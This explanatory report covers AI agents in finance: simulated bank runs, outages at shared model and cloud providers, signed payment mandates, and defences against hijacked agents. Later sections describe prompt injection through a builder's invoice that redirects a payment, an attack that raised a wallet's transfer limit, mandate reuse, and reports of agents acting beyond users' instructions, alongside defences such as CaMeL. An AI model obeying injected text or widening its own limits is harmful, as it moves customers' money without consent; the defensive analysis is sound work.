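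Assistants such as Muse run on language models, so the more reassuring half of the experiment's findings applies to them. But the language models in the fund did not learn from past losses and had no standing instructions to withdraw on a rumour. An assistant with a memory might record that a customer once lost money in a bank failure. The experiment also used a fund rather than a bank, although the researchers argue that their findings extend to bank runs.

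### Simulated depositors on a social network

Rajan and Ruaño used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to simulate human depositors at SVB, First Republic (a second bank that failed in 2023) and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors at each. In every round, which represented about four hours, the model received a depositor's profile, the bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and posts from other depositors. It then chose to withdraw or stay, and could write a post of its own.

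In the main run, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. The paper reports that 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. Those rates are too high to match the banks' total deposit losses, perhaps because they include requests that the banks did not process. They also come from a single run, so the only informative result is that uninsured depositors withdrew at a higher rate, not the size of the gap.

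A larger set of simulations modeled how trouble at SVB spread to First Republic. The table shows how often First Republic failed in 20 runs of each setting.

| Links in the simulation | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News about SVB reaching First Republic's depositors | 5% |
| Depositors at each bank reading each other's posts | 5% |
| Some depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
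| Shared depositors and posts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

With 20 runs per setting, a 5% failure rate is a single failure. The jump from 20% to 65% is more convincing and suggests that shared customers and social media are much more dangerous together than separately. Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point when the strength of the news link passes about 0.10, but their figures only weakly support this, since First Republic still failed in only 35% to 55% of runs at a strength of 0.15.

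Some of the results follow from the simulation's design. The researchers scripted part of SVB's decline and told uninsured depositors, in the instructions, that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed. The instructions also listed worried neighbours and heavy withdrawals as reasons to leave. Withdrawn money disappeared from the simulation instead of moving to another bank, so it could not strengthen a safer one.

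Most importantly, the simulation models people using social media rather than agents managing money. Agents could still create the same kinds of links between banks. For example, an agent that monitors a customer's accounts at two banks could respond to trouble at the first by withdrawing the customer's money from the second, which would take it less than four hours.

### Can a bank talk depositors out of leaving?

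In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Sophia Kazinnik, who also worked on the ECB experiment, studied what a bank could say during a panic. Kazinnik gave language models the profiles of a representative population and showed them a viral post about a bank in trouble. The *Online Appendix for "Bank Run, Interrupted"* lists eight versions of the survey, including an email or text from the bank, a message from the president, a message from the Federal Reserve and a placebo. Each simulated respondent then said whether they would withdraw their money and why.

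Kazinnik checked the models' answers against those of people, tested more versions of the messages and used the results to simulate how withdrawals would spread. Substantially fewer respondents intended to withdraw when the bank sent them a direct, personal message that gave strong reassurance and said explicitly that the bank would survive.

The study measured what simulated people intended to do, which may differ from what real depositors do in a crisis. Agents would also make the method harder to use. A reassuring email that arrives an hour into a panic would not help if agents had moved the deposits in the first minute. An agent that trusts such emails could also be fooled by forged ones, and a fraudster could also send it a forged warning.

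A bank might do better to publish its cash position in a signed, machine-readable form that agents could check. This would help a sound bank but speed up a run on a weak one.

### Barr's warning and the experts who doubt it

Federal Reserve governor Barr warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up bank runs so much that they take only minutes, according to Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*. Barr had evidence that agents were already trying to act in customers' accounts, but the run he described was hypothetical, and he did not estimate how likely it was.

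Six weeks earlier, the experts in Crosman's report for the trade newspaper American Banker had called such runs possible but unlikely. They doubted that Muse or another agent would soon move *all* consumers' deposits out of their banks.

Both views can be right. The experts were probably correct about the near future, because the largest banks were about to announce bans on transfers by outside agents. But a run can happen even if millions of households with small, insured balances leave their money where it is. SVB closed after about a quarter of its deposits left in a day, and a few large depositors drove the withdrawals across the 22 banks that month.

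Agents run by companies are therefore more worrying than agents run by households. Mukherjee expects suppliers of corporate finance software, such as Kyriba, SAP and Oracle, to offer tools that decide where a company keeps its cash. A company may have millions of dollars above the insurance limit, accounts at several banks and permission to make large transfers. If many companies used the same software with the same safety settings, that software could start a run even if no household used Muse.

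Large depositors moved their money quickly in 2023 without agents, which limits how much agents could worsen a run. Shortening a run from two days to ten minutes matters only if the bank or the central bank could have used those two days to stop it.

### What would slow a run

If a customer's deposits are fully insured, an agent has no reason to withdraw them during a run. An agent could also make the system safer by splitting a large balance between several banks so that all of it stays insured. The IMF lists wider deposit insurance among the ways to contain fast runs. But if insurance covered every deposit, customers and their agents would have little reason to avoid badly run banks.

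Transfer limits give a bank more time during a run. Rajan and Ruaño's simulated banks paid out at most 10% of their original deposits every four hours. At that pace, the bank in the example would pass its $38 million limit in the fourth round, up to 16 hours after the run began. Daily limits on household accounts work similarly, but companies need to make large payments for wages and supplies, so banks can't limit their transfers as tightly.

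If a customer has only one bank account, an agent must open another before it can move the deposits. This usually requires proof of identity, which can take longer than a panic. An agent that has already opened a second account to earn a better rate can send money there without this delay, so the search for better rates could make a later run faster. Identity checks on withdrawals can also stop a bank from mistaking fraud for a genuine run, according to PYMNTS.

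A bank could also delay large transfers or, in an emergency, suspend withdrawals. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a credible suspension can prevent a panic because depositors know that the bank will not have to sell all its loans cheaply. In practice, though, a delay can look like a sign of trouble, and agents that know a bank may suspend withdrawals have a reason to withdraw sooner. Anand and colleagues suggest tools such as circuit breakers to curb a rush out of investments.

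None of these measures makes a weak bank stronger. The formula shows how much more the bank in the example could withstand if it changed its finances:

| Change | Withdrawals the bank can survive |
|---|---|
| None | $38 million |
| Twice the cash, with the same cushion | $48 million |
| Twice the cushion, with the same cash | $67 million |
| Loans sell for 95 cents instead of 85 | All $100 million |

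Emergency lending by a central bank works like the last row, because a bank facing a run can borrow against its loans instead of selling them cheaply. Foster argues that only the Federal Reserve's lending can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, and that the Fed can't do this using three-month-old reports. He wants banks to use shared, open-source software that shows regulators in real time which assets a bank can pledge for a loan, even if a run starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Foster says the largest banks already have such systems internally, but small community banks don't.

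## What happens when an AI provider shared by many banks fails?

A failure at a shared AI provider can stop many banks' agents at once. Unlike a bank run, it doesn't start with depositors or their agents deciding to leave.

Several suppliers that banks share failed between 2024 and 2026. The failures kept customers out of their accounts, interrupted card payments and delayed settlement (the exchange of money and securities after a trade). Agents did not cause any of the outages described below, and the financial system kept working. An outage at a model provider would probably do limited damage today, because few banks use agents for vital work. The damage would grow if banks gave agents more to do and kept fewer staff who could take over.

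### The layers beneath a bank's agent

A bank's agent relies on at least five kinds of service, which may come from five different companies.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the answers and tool calls | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The agent stops or gives worse answers |
| Cloud | Rents out the computers that run the model, and often the bank's own software | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | The agent may stop along with the bank's app and card payments |
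| Data feed | Supplies prices, news or account data | Bloomberg, Plaid | The agent works from old or missing figures |
| Identity service | Confirms which person or program is logging in | Microsoft, Okta | The agent runs but can't open any accounts |
| Connecting software | Carries messages between the model and its tools | Model routers, Model Context Protocol servers | Tool calls fail or get lost |

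An AI assistant can lose much of its usefulness while its model still works, if another service it relies on fails. When Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, some features of its Copilot assistant also stopped because they needed data from users' inboxes (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*).

AI providers also depend on cloud companies. OpenAI rents computers from them, and in late December 2024 a power failure at a supplier's data centre disrupted ChatGPT for hours. A bank that buys its model from OpenAI and its computing from Microsoft has two contracts, but both services could fail for the same reason.

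The Bank of England and the FCA measured this concentration in their 2024 survey of AI in British finance. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Outside companies had built a third of the reported AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. These figures are based on how often firms named a supplier, which is a poor measure of how many customers or payments depend on it. They also predate most banks' work on agents, but they still suggest that a shared cloud provider is more likely than a shared model provider to cause banks to fail simultaneously.

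### How sharing a supplier changes the odds

Suppose seven banks use seven different model providers, and each provider is down on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all seven banks lose their agents on the same day is (1/1,000)⁷, or 10⁻²¹, which is effectively zero. If all seven use one equally reliable provider, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so they would all lose their agents on the same day about once every three years.

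Each of the seven banks loses service on one day in 1,000, whether or not they share a provider. With separate providers, at least one bank has a problem on about 0.7% of days, compared with 0.1% when they share. But when they share, all seven fail together, so a customer with accounts at two banks can't switch to the other, as they usually could if only one had failed.

The figure of 10⁻²¹ assumes that the providers fail independently. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a single cloud that all seven use, that cloud's failures take down every bank's agents on one day in 10,000. A failure of all seven providers is then only ten times less likely than a failure of one, and a bank that counted its providers without checking what they share would greatly overestimate its safety.

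### Outages, bad answers, faulty updates and attacks

A total outage is the easiest failure to detect, because the agent returns an error or nothing. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours, including the API that other companies' software uses to reach its models. OpenAI blamed new monitoring software that had overloaded the system controlling its servers. Few financial firms disclose which model their assistants run on, so the effect on banks is hard to measure.

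A model can also keep answering while its answers get worse. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure reduced the quality of some of Claude's responses. One fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that its usual tests had missed the decline, and the company took weeks to find and fix all three faults.

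A fault that spoils some of a model's answers while the service keeps running could be worse for a bank than an outage. If agents handle 800,000 customer contacts a day and the fault spoils 1% of the answers, 8,000 customers a day get bad information and nobody switches to a backup. The bank could check for such faults by regularly sending the model questions with known answers. If the fault strikes at random, a set of 100 questions would miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a set of 500 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Both sets could miss a fault that affects only one kind of request, such as questions about mortgages.

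Faulty updates spread quickly because suppliers send them to every customer automatically. On 19 July 2024, in an incident that didn't involve agents, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for software that protects Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, so recovery took days. Bank employees in several countries couldn't log in, and the outage interrupted the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost banks among the 500 largest US companies $1.15 billion.

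An attacker who breaks into a supplier can send out harmful code by the same route. CrowdStrike's mistake would have crashed far fewer machines if the company had sent the update to a small group first. A bank can take a similar precaution by staying on a fixed version of a model and trying the replacement on a few customers first. But providers eventually retire old versions, and a new one may behave quite differently, as the two versions of Llama did in the simulated markets.

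The probability calculation does not hold for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a busy day and hit the backup as well. The Bank of England's committee judged in November 2026 that more capable open-weight models would help malicious users find weaknesses faster, including ones that many firms and suppliers share. It also expected well-deployed AI to strengthen defences by helping firms find and fix them first.

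The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to global markets, had given a similar warning in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that frontier AI (the most advanced models) could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He urged firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Bailey was mainly concerned about attackers using AI, so the letter is weaker evidence about the reliability of the models that banks use.

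A supplier may also have to shut down its own service as a precaution. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, notes in its summary of the Bank's July 2026 report that shutting down a shared service in this way could disrupt many firms, just as a break-in could. A model provider that discovered an intruder might be right to switch the model off, even though every bank using it would lose its agents.

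### Two outages in autumn 2026

The Bank of England's November record cited recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft, neither of which began with an AI model, as examples of one supplier disrupting many firms.

Google's failure started at 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, when a London data centre lost its outside power supply. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut reported problems (ABC News, *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks*, 2026). The outage affected services including Revolut's card payments (Ingham, *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*, 2026).

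The disruption in London also reached Singapore, where Revolut listed 27 services as partly unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). Customers there would have had no reason to know that their bank depended on a data centre in Britain.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and affected organisations in more than 70 countries. Some customers still lacked full service 30 hours later. Microsoft traced the failure to a problem that was introduced during an earlier network upgrade and surfaced after a more recent change. According to Deutscher, the company said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused it.

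Banks kept trading during a Microsoft outage but lost access to the emails they use to check trades, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg reporting. UBS's head of execution sales for Australia and New Zealand moved to other channels and added checks of trade summaries. Staff at CMC Markets in Singapore relied more on phone calls and WhatsApp. A bond strategist at BNP Paribas Asset Management in Tokyo said trades were still going through while settlement staff faced a growing queue of confirmations. Some banks in Singapore could not complete financing deals.

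People could switch to the telephone because they knew whom to call and what to ask. An agent that confirmed trades by email would have needed another approved channel, and a person taking over from it would have needed to know which confirmations it had already sent.

Neither outage brought down a bank, but a longer one could cause financial problems. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank's committee, has described how an outage can leave firms short of cash by disrupting payments and settlement. Firms may also miss margin calls, which are demands for extra money to cover possible trading losses, and worried customers may withdraw deposits. An outage has these effects only if it disrupts payments, since a bank whose chatbot fails can still pay its debts.

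### When 780,000 customers get no answer

Suppose a bank receives a million customer contacts a day. AI agents handle 80% of them and staff handle the other 200,000, though staff could manage up to 220,000 if necessary. If the agents stop for a day, 780,000 contacts go unanswered. If seven such banks share the provider, the total is almost 5.5 million unanswered contacts.

The problem grows as the bank relies more on agents. The table assumes the bank always has enough staff to handle 10% more than their normal share of the work.

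| Contacts that agents normally handle | Contacts that staff can handle in an outage | Contacts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 880,000 | 120,000 |
| 50% | 550,000 | 450,000 |
| 80% | 220,000 | 780,000 |

In the last case, a six-hour outage would leave about 195,000 contacts unanswered if they arrived evenly through the day. A real outage would probably leave more, because customers would call to ask what was wrong and call again when nobody replied. A full-day outage would leave a backlog of 780,000. Once the agents returned, staff would have spare capacity for 20,000 contacts a day, so they would need 39 days to clear that backlog on their own. The agents could clear it much faster if the provider had spare computing power.

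Many of these contacts, such as questions about mortgage rates, could wait until the next day, but a customer reporting a stolen card may lose money within minutes. If 2% of contacts are urgent, staff could easily handle those 20,000, provided the bank can identify them without the agent. A separate telephone number for fraud and lost cards would identify them, but an AI system that sorts calls for every department would fail along with the agents that answer them.

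The consequences are more serious if a model helps approve payments. Suppose an agent reviews payments that the bank's fraud software has flagged. If its model fails, the bank must either hold those payments, which could delay wages and house purchases, or release them and let some fraud through. If many banks face that choice at once, the outage starts to affect payments as a vital service.

Trading agents create a different problem because they may stop while they still hold shares. A stop-loss that exists only in the model's report, as in TradingAgents, won't trigger a sale once the model stops. An outage would help the market if it paused a wave of automated selling, but it would deepen a fall if it stopped agents that had been buying underpriced shares.

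### When does a backup work?

A bank's most obvious fallback is a model from another provider. Software can redirect requests to it within seconds, so in principle customers need not notice the failure, but several things can stop the switch from working in practice.

A bank's backup model may depend on the same outside service as the model it replaces. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. A bank that used an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model to back each other up, and reached both through the affected service, would have lost access to both. Banks therefore need to identify the cloud, identity service and connecting software that each backup depends on.

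Spare capacity can run out as well. Suppose three model providers each serve a third of all banks and have room for 20% more work. If one fails and its customers all switch, the other two can handle only 80% of the total demand. Google's outage in October showed the problem on a small scale. Google Cloud reported that moving customers' work out of the failed data centre slowed services and raised error rates across the rest of the London region. Moving the work still helped, since the main impact ended within hours, but it also disrupted some customers who had not lost power.

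A backup model may behave differently with the same instructions. Going by the LivePI results, an emergency switch from Claude Opus 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro could have made a bank's agent nearly three times as easy to hijack. An attacker might cause the outage to force the switch. A bank can reduce this danger by testing the backup beforehand with its real tools and instructions, and by giving it less authority, for example by letting it answer questions but not add payees.

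If a model fails partway through a task, its backup may repeat work already done. Suppose the agent has asked for a £1,200 transfer when the connection drops. The backup model sees the customer's request but no confirmation, so it asks for the transfer again, and £2,400 could leave the customer's current account. The bank can prevent this by giving each customer request a unique number and having the payment software refuse to process the same number twice.

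Older technology is often a better fallback for simple jobs. A fixed menu can show a balance, freeze a card or list recent payments without a language model. If such a menu dealt with half of the 800,000 contacts agents normally handle, unanswered contacts in the example would fall from 780,000 to 380,000. But the menu needs to run on different computers from the agent. During Google's outage, customers also had trouble with ordinary banking services, and a rule-based chatbot in the same data centre would not have helped them.

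Staff can handle unusual cases and work by telephone, as they did during the Microsoft outage, but they are the slowest fallback to rebuild. A bank can sign a contract with a second model provider in weeks, but if it has let most of its experienced staff go, it cannot replace their knowledge once an outage begins. Regular drills without the agents would maintain that knowledge and show how many customer contacts staff could handle.

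A more expensive approach is to run on several clouds all the time, as the payments company Form3 does, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. All of the clouds carry real work every day, so the company knows they function before it needs them. This protects well against a power failure in one building, but it would do much less against a faulty update that the company itself installed everywhere.

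The Bank of England's committee said in November that all firms should have credible backups for vital services. Its examples included copies of data that nobody can alter, the ability to rebuild important systems from scratch, and a separate environment a firm can switch to. The Bank is also working with the industry to identify the minimum activities in payments and markets that must continue after severe disruption, starting with payments and trading in British government debt. Putting payments before services such as chatbots is sensible because customers would find a day without a working card harder to manage.

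### What the UK and EU regimes cover

A bank that dislikes its cloud provider's backup plans has limited power to change them, because it is one customer among many. Regulators historically had authority over the bank but not the supplier. The UK's regime for critical third parties gives regulators authority over outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' advice. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make and enforce rules, demand information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

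The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the relevant British or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These five mostly supply financial data, investment software and payment services. The law doesn't limit how many companies can be designated, though the government expects the list to stay short.

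A designated company must manage risks to the services it provides and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* reports that the regulators can require a company to test how it would cope with severe scenarios, assess itself against the rules, report incidents in stages and accept reviews by outside specialists.

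These powers apply only to particular services on which the financial system depends, and designation is not the same as authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A bank remains responsible for managing the risk, so it cannot cite its supplier's designation as proof that the supplier is safe.

The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 it designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The same data centres and software often serve banks in both the UK and the EU, so without cooperation a supplier would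 have to answer two sets of questions during an outage.

Neither the UK's nine companies nor the EU's original 19 included OpenAI or Anthropic. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The Treasury has done this for cloud providers. Their designation can partly cover AI models, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models, but only if those models form part of a service that the regulators oversee.

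Regulators also need to know which suppliers banks depend on. From 18 March 2027, British financial firms must give the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA more detailed reports on their important outside suppliers, in a common format. The Bank's committee expects these reports to help it find concentrations and single points of failure. Their value for AI will depend on whether they also list the model and cloud service each supplier uses. If they list only the chatbot supplier, seven banks that use different suppliers but share a model or cloud service would look independent.

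The committee said the regime would only partly address some risks from frontier AI, and that the authorities would keep assessing the systemic risks of AI providers. One gap is that oversight of a supplier's resilience can shorten an outage but does little to stop identical agents from all responding badly to the same false headline while every server works normally. Running a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers protects banks from an outage at its developer, but they all inherit any hidden flaw in the model and may have no supplier to call for help.

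The regime was also slow to start. The government announced its plans in 2022 and designated the first companies four years later, while the leading AI models changed many times. According to UK Finance, the Bank also expects important technology suppliers that have not been designated to be resilient, and is considering adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests, with an emphasis on disruption that hits several firms at once and leaves little time to respond.

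Customers' own agents are harder to cover, because the regime deals with suppliers to financial firms. If a million people used the same assistant to pay their bills and it failed on the last day of the month, their banks would have no contract with the company responsible and might not know which payments the assistant had been due to make.

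## How can an agent's authority be checked and limited?

Some major banks found agents trying to act in retail accounts but could not verify "authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions", as Barr put it in the November 2026 speech that Charles quotes.

Digital signatures can establish which agent sent a request and what the customer approved. They cannot make the agent choose well, so a bank also needs limits that still work after someone has hijacked the model. Asking a person to approve each action helps only if the requests are rare enough for that person to read them properly.

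### Three questions for a bank

Barr's three terms correspond to three questions that a bank must answer before it acts on an agent's request:

- **Which agent is this?** The bank needs to identify the software and the company that runs it.
- **Did this customer appoint it?** A well-known agent may be working for somebody else, or the customer may have dismissed it last week.
- **Does this action match what the customer wanted?** An agent that the customer did appoint to pay bills may have read a false invoice.

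A password is poor evidence on any of these questions, because any person or program that has it can log in. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the agents that banks detected had generally logged in with the customer's permission and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

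The evidence for that last group is thin. It comes from unnamed people, and a bank that never saw the customer's instructions can't easily tell whether an agent is disobeying them or carrying out an odd request. Morgan Stanley, which had begun to block outside agents, told Mills it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

Blocking agents, or giving them read-only access to accounts, avoids the second and third questions for payments but gives up some of the benefits. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, lists the £300 billion held in low-interest British accounts among the problems that AI could help fix. Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values, but not for a ban.

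### A signed mandate for one purchase

A mandate is a record of what a customer has authorised an agent to do, and digital signatures make it checkable. The customer's phone, for example, can hold a secret key and use it to compute a code from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from that secret key and that nobody has altered the document since.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for such mandates, in September 2025. Google later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, and released a version that lets agents pay while the customer is away. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The purchase would work roughly like this:

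1. The agent repeats the task back to the customer as a set of limits, such as this model of shoe, for less than $100, before Friday.
2. A trusted screen shows the limits, and the customer approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. This creates two signed "open" mandates, one covering what to buy and the other how to pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so a different agent cannot use them.
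3. The price drops to $95. The shop sends the agent a signed basket listing the shoes and the price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates for this basket. Each includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the basket that would change if anyone altered it.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the customer's card details, checks the payment mandate against the customer's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a credential for the purchase.
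6. The shop checks the other mandate against its basket and the customer's limits, then takes the payment.
7. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the customer is present, they approve the final basket themselves, so no open mandate is needed. A shop that is unsure what an absent customer wants can make them return to confirm.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted screen must not use a language model, and every check must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) fits the mandates into a wider standard for online shopping. It requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signature, so the shop can't later claim that it offered a different basket.

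Suppose an attacker uses text on a web page to make the agent try to buy a $900 phone. The purchase fails at steps 5 and 6 because it breaks the customer's limits. But a hijacked agent could still choose a dishonest shop if the customer didn't name one, or write misleading limits at step 1 that the customer might approve without reading.

A thief who controls an agent could try to use one mandate several times. Ten purchases at $95 would each satisfy a limit of $100 but together cost $950. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but the thief can make the agent ignore that rule. The credential provider could prevent this by recording which mandates it has honoured and refusing to honour them again.

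The first version of AP2 covered card payments and similar methods, in which the shop collects the money. Bank transfers, in which the customer's bank sends the money, were planned for later. The first version would not have covered the builder's altered invoice, paid by transfer.

### What the main payment schemes prove

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved agents from other bots. Websites had usually identified agents by the program name and internet address in each request, but Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that senders can fake both. Under Visa's protocol, the agent signs its request with a key. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, then checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

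Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* state that a valid signature shows the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. At the launch, Visa explained that the request also indicates whether the agent is there to browse or buy, and carries data that helps the shop recognise the customer. This mainly identifies the agent, since recognising the customer does not prove that the customer wants this purchase.

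Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. It ties the customer to a key, often one held on their device, and records the limits they set for the agent. Shops, card networks and card issuers can check that record without relying on the agent company's private logs, and each sees only the part it needs. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as the evidence layer that complements AP2, although it can work with other protocols.

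| Scheme | What it proves | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The customer approved this purchase, or set limits that it satisfies | Make a bad purchase within the limits, or propose misleading limits |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request and nobody changed it on the way | Sign the attacker's request with its own valid key |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The customer's key approved these limits | Spend within the limits on something the customer wouldn't want |

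The schemes can be combined, since a shop could use Visa's to recognise the agent and one of the others to check its authority. None of them can verify what the customer actually wanted, so a signature protects customers less the more freedom they give the agent. Almost any £49 purchase satisfies a mandate for "a birthday present under £50", whereas a thief could do very little with a mandate for one named item.

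A specification describes what should happen when everyone follows it, which is weaker evidence than a test against real attackers. The variety of schemes is also a problem. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem quotes Breeden asking how authorities could avoid "fragmentation and walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems develop separate protocols. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the UK does not yet define an agent's identity. The firm summarises the Mills Review as calling for authority that is bounded, verifiable and revocable by the customer.

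### Limits that hold after a hijack

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A budgeting agent needs no payment tool, but an agent that pays bills does, so a bank has to combine several protections. The table shows how the main ones apply to the earlier example, in which a hidden line in a builder's £240 invoice gives the attacker's account number.

| Protection | Effect on the £240 invoice attack | Drawback |
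|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay existing payees but can't add new ones | Stops it | The customer must add each new builder or shop |
| A model without tools reads the invoice | Blocks hidden commands, but may pass on the false account number | Some tasks become harder to automate |
| A £500 limit on each payment | None, because £240 is below it | A higher limit would protect even less |
| A check of the payee's name against the account | Warns of a mismatch, unless the thief's account has a similar name | Honest businesses sometimes use accounts in other names |
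| A 24-hour delay for new payees | Gives the customer time to cancel | Urgent payments arrive late |
| Approval for new payees | Stops it if the customer checks the account number | The customer may approve without looking |
| Revocation of the agent's access | Prevents further payments, but not the first | Someone has to notice the problem |

The amount limit does not stop the payment because the thief asked for an ordinary sum. If the limit also covered the daily total, it would reduce the loss from repeated attempts. For example, a daily limit of £500 would allow only the first two of twenty £240 payments, so the thief would get £480 instead of £4,800.

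The software that enforces a limit must also keep the agent from raising it. In the theft from Grok's wallet, the attacker first expanded what the wallet could transfer and then asked for the tokens. Changing a limit, adding a payee and turning off notifications should therefore require more authority than paying a bill.

Payment delays can also fail as a safeguard. A bank that holds a payment for a day usually tells the customer by email or text, but a hijacked agent that sorts the customer's email could hide the message. A notification in the bank's own app, on a phone the agent doesn't control, would be safer.

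Permissions should also expire. Suppose an agent may spend £100 a day and a thief secretly takes it over. A 30-day permission puts £3,000 at risk, while one the customer must renew daily puts £100 at risk. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. But daily renewal would annoy customers who want to delegate their bills, so a bank might reserve it for larger sums.

These rules do not depend on recognising an attack, which is a considerable advantage over the guard models in FinVault. Those models missed many attacks and flagged legitimate requests. Trading agents need comparable limits on positions and losses, but a payee check has no equivalent in a market where the seller is usually anonymous.

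### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the controls

An agent is easiest to hijack when the model that reads an invoice also decides which tool to use next. In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that separates the two jobs. It would handle the request "pay the builder's invoice" like this:

1. A planning model sees the customer's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the payment.
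2. A second model reads the invoice and fills in those two values. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before every tool call, the software applies fixed policies. One might allow payments only to accounts that the customer has typed in or paid before.

A hidden instruction to raise the transfer limit would have no effect, because the program contains no step that changes the limit and the model that read the instruction cannot add one. The false account number is more dangerous, because the program needs an account number and the second model may supply the wrong one. Only the policy in step 4 would save the £240. It works because the software has a record that the number came from an email.

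AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. With its protections on, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped nearly all the attacks. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge.

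The models in that test are old, so completion rates may be different today. The protection should change less with newer models because fixed code enforces it. Tripling the cost of a model's work is probably acceptable for payments, where the money saved by preventing one theft could pay for thousands of extra model calls, but it is less attractive for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

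CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. It has trouble with requests such as "do what my accountant's email says", because the planning model can't read the email that contains the plan. It also doesn't check whether information is true. A trading program that sells on bad news would still sell on a fake headline, even if every tool call followed the customer's original instructions.

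A bank could start with a simpler defense, such as the text filter and fixed checks on tool calls that worked well in the LivePI test. In that system, the same model did both the reading and the planning, so security depended more on the designers having anticipated the attacker's methods.

### When people catch errors and when they approve by habit

CaMeL can prompt the user to approve a step that its policies would otherwise block. This helps when the step is legitimate, such as a payment to a new builder. If the prompts come too often, the user may get used to approving them without reading them.

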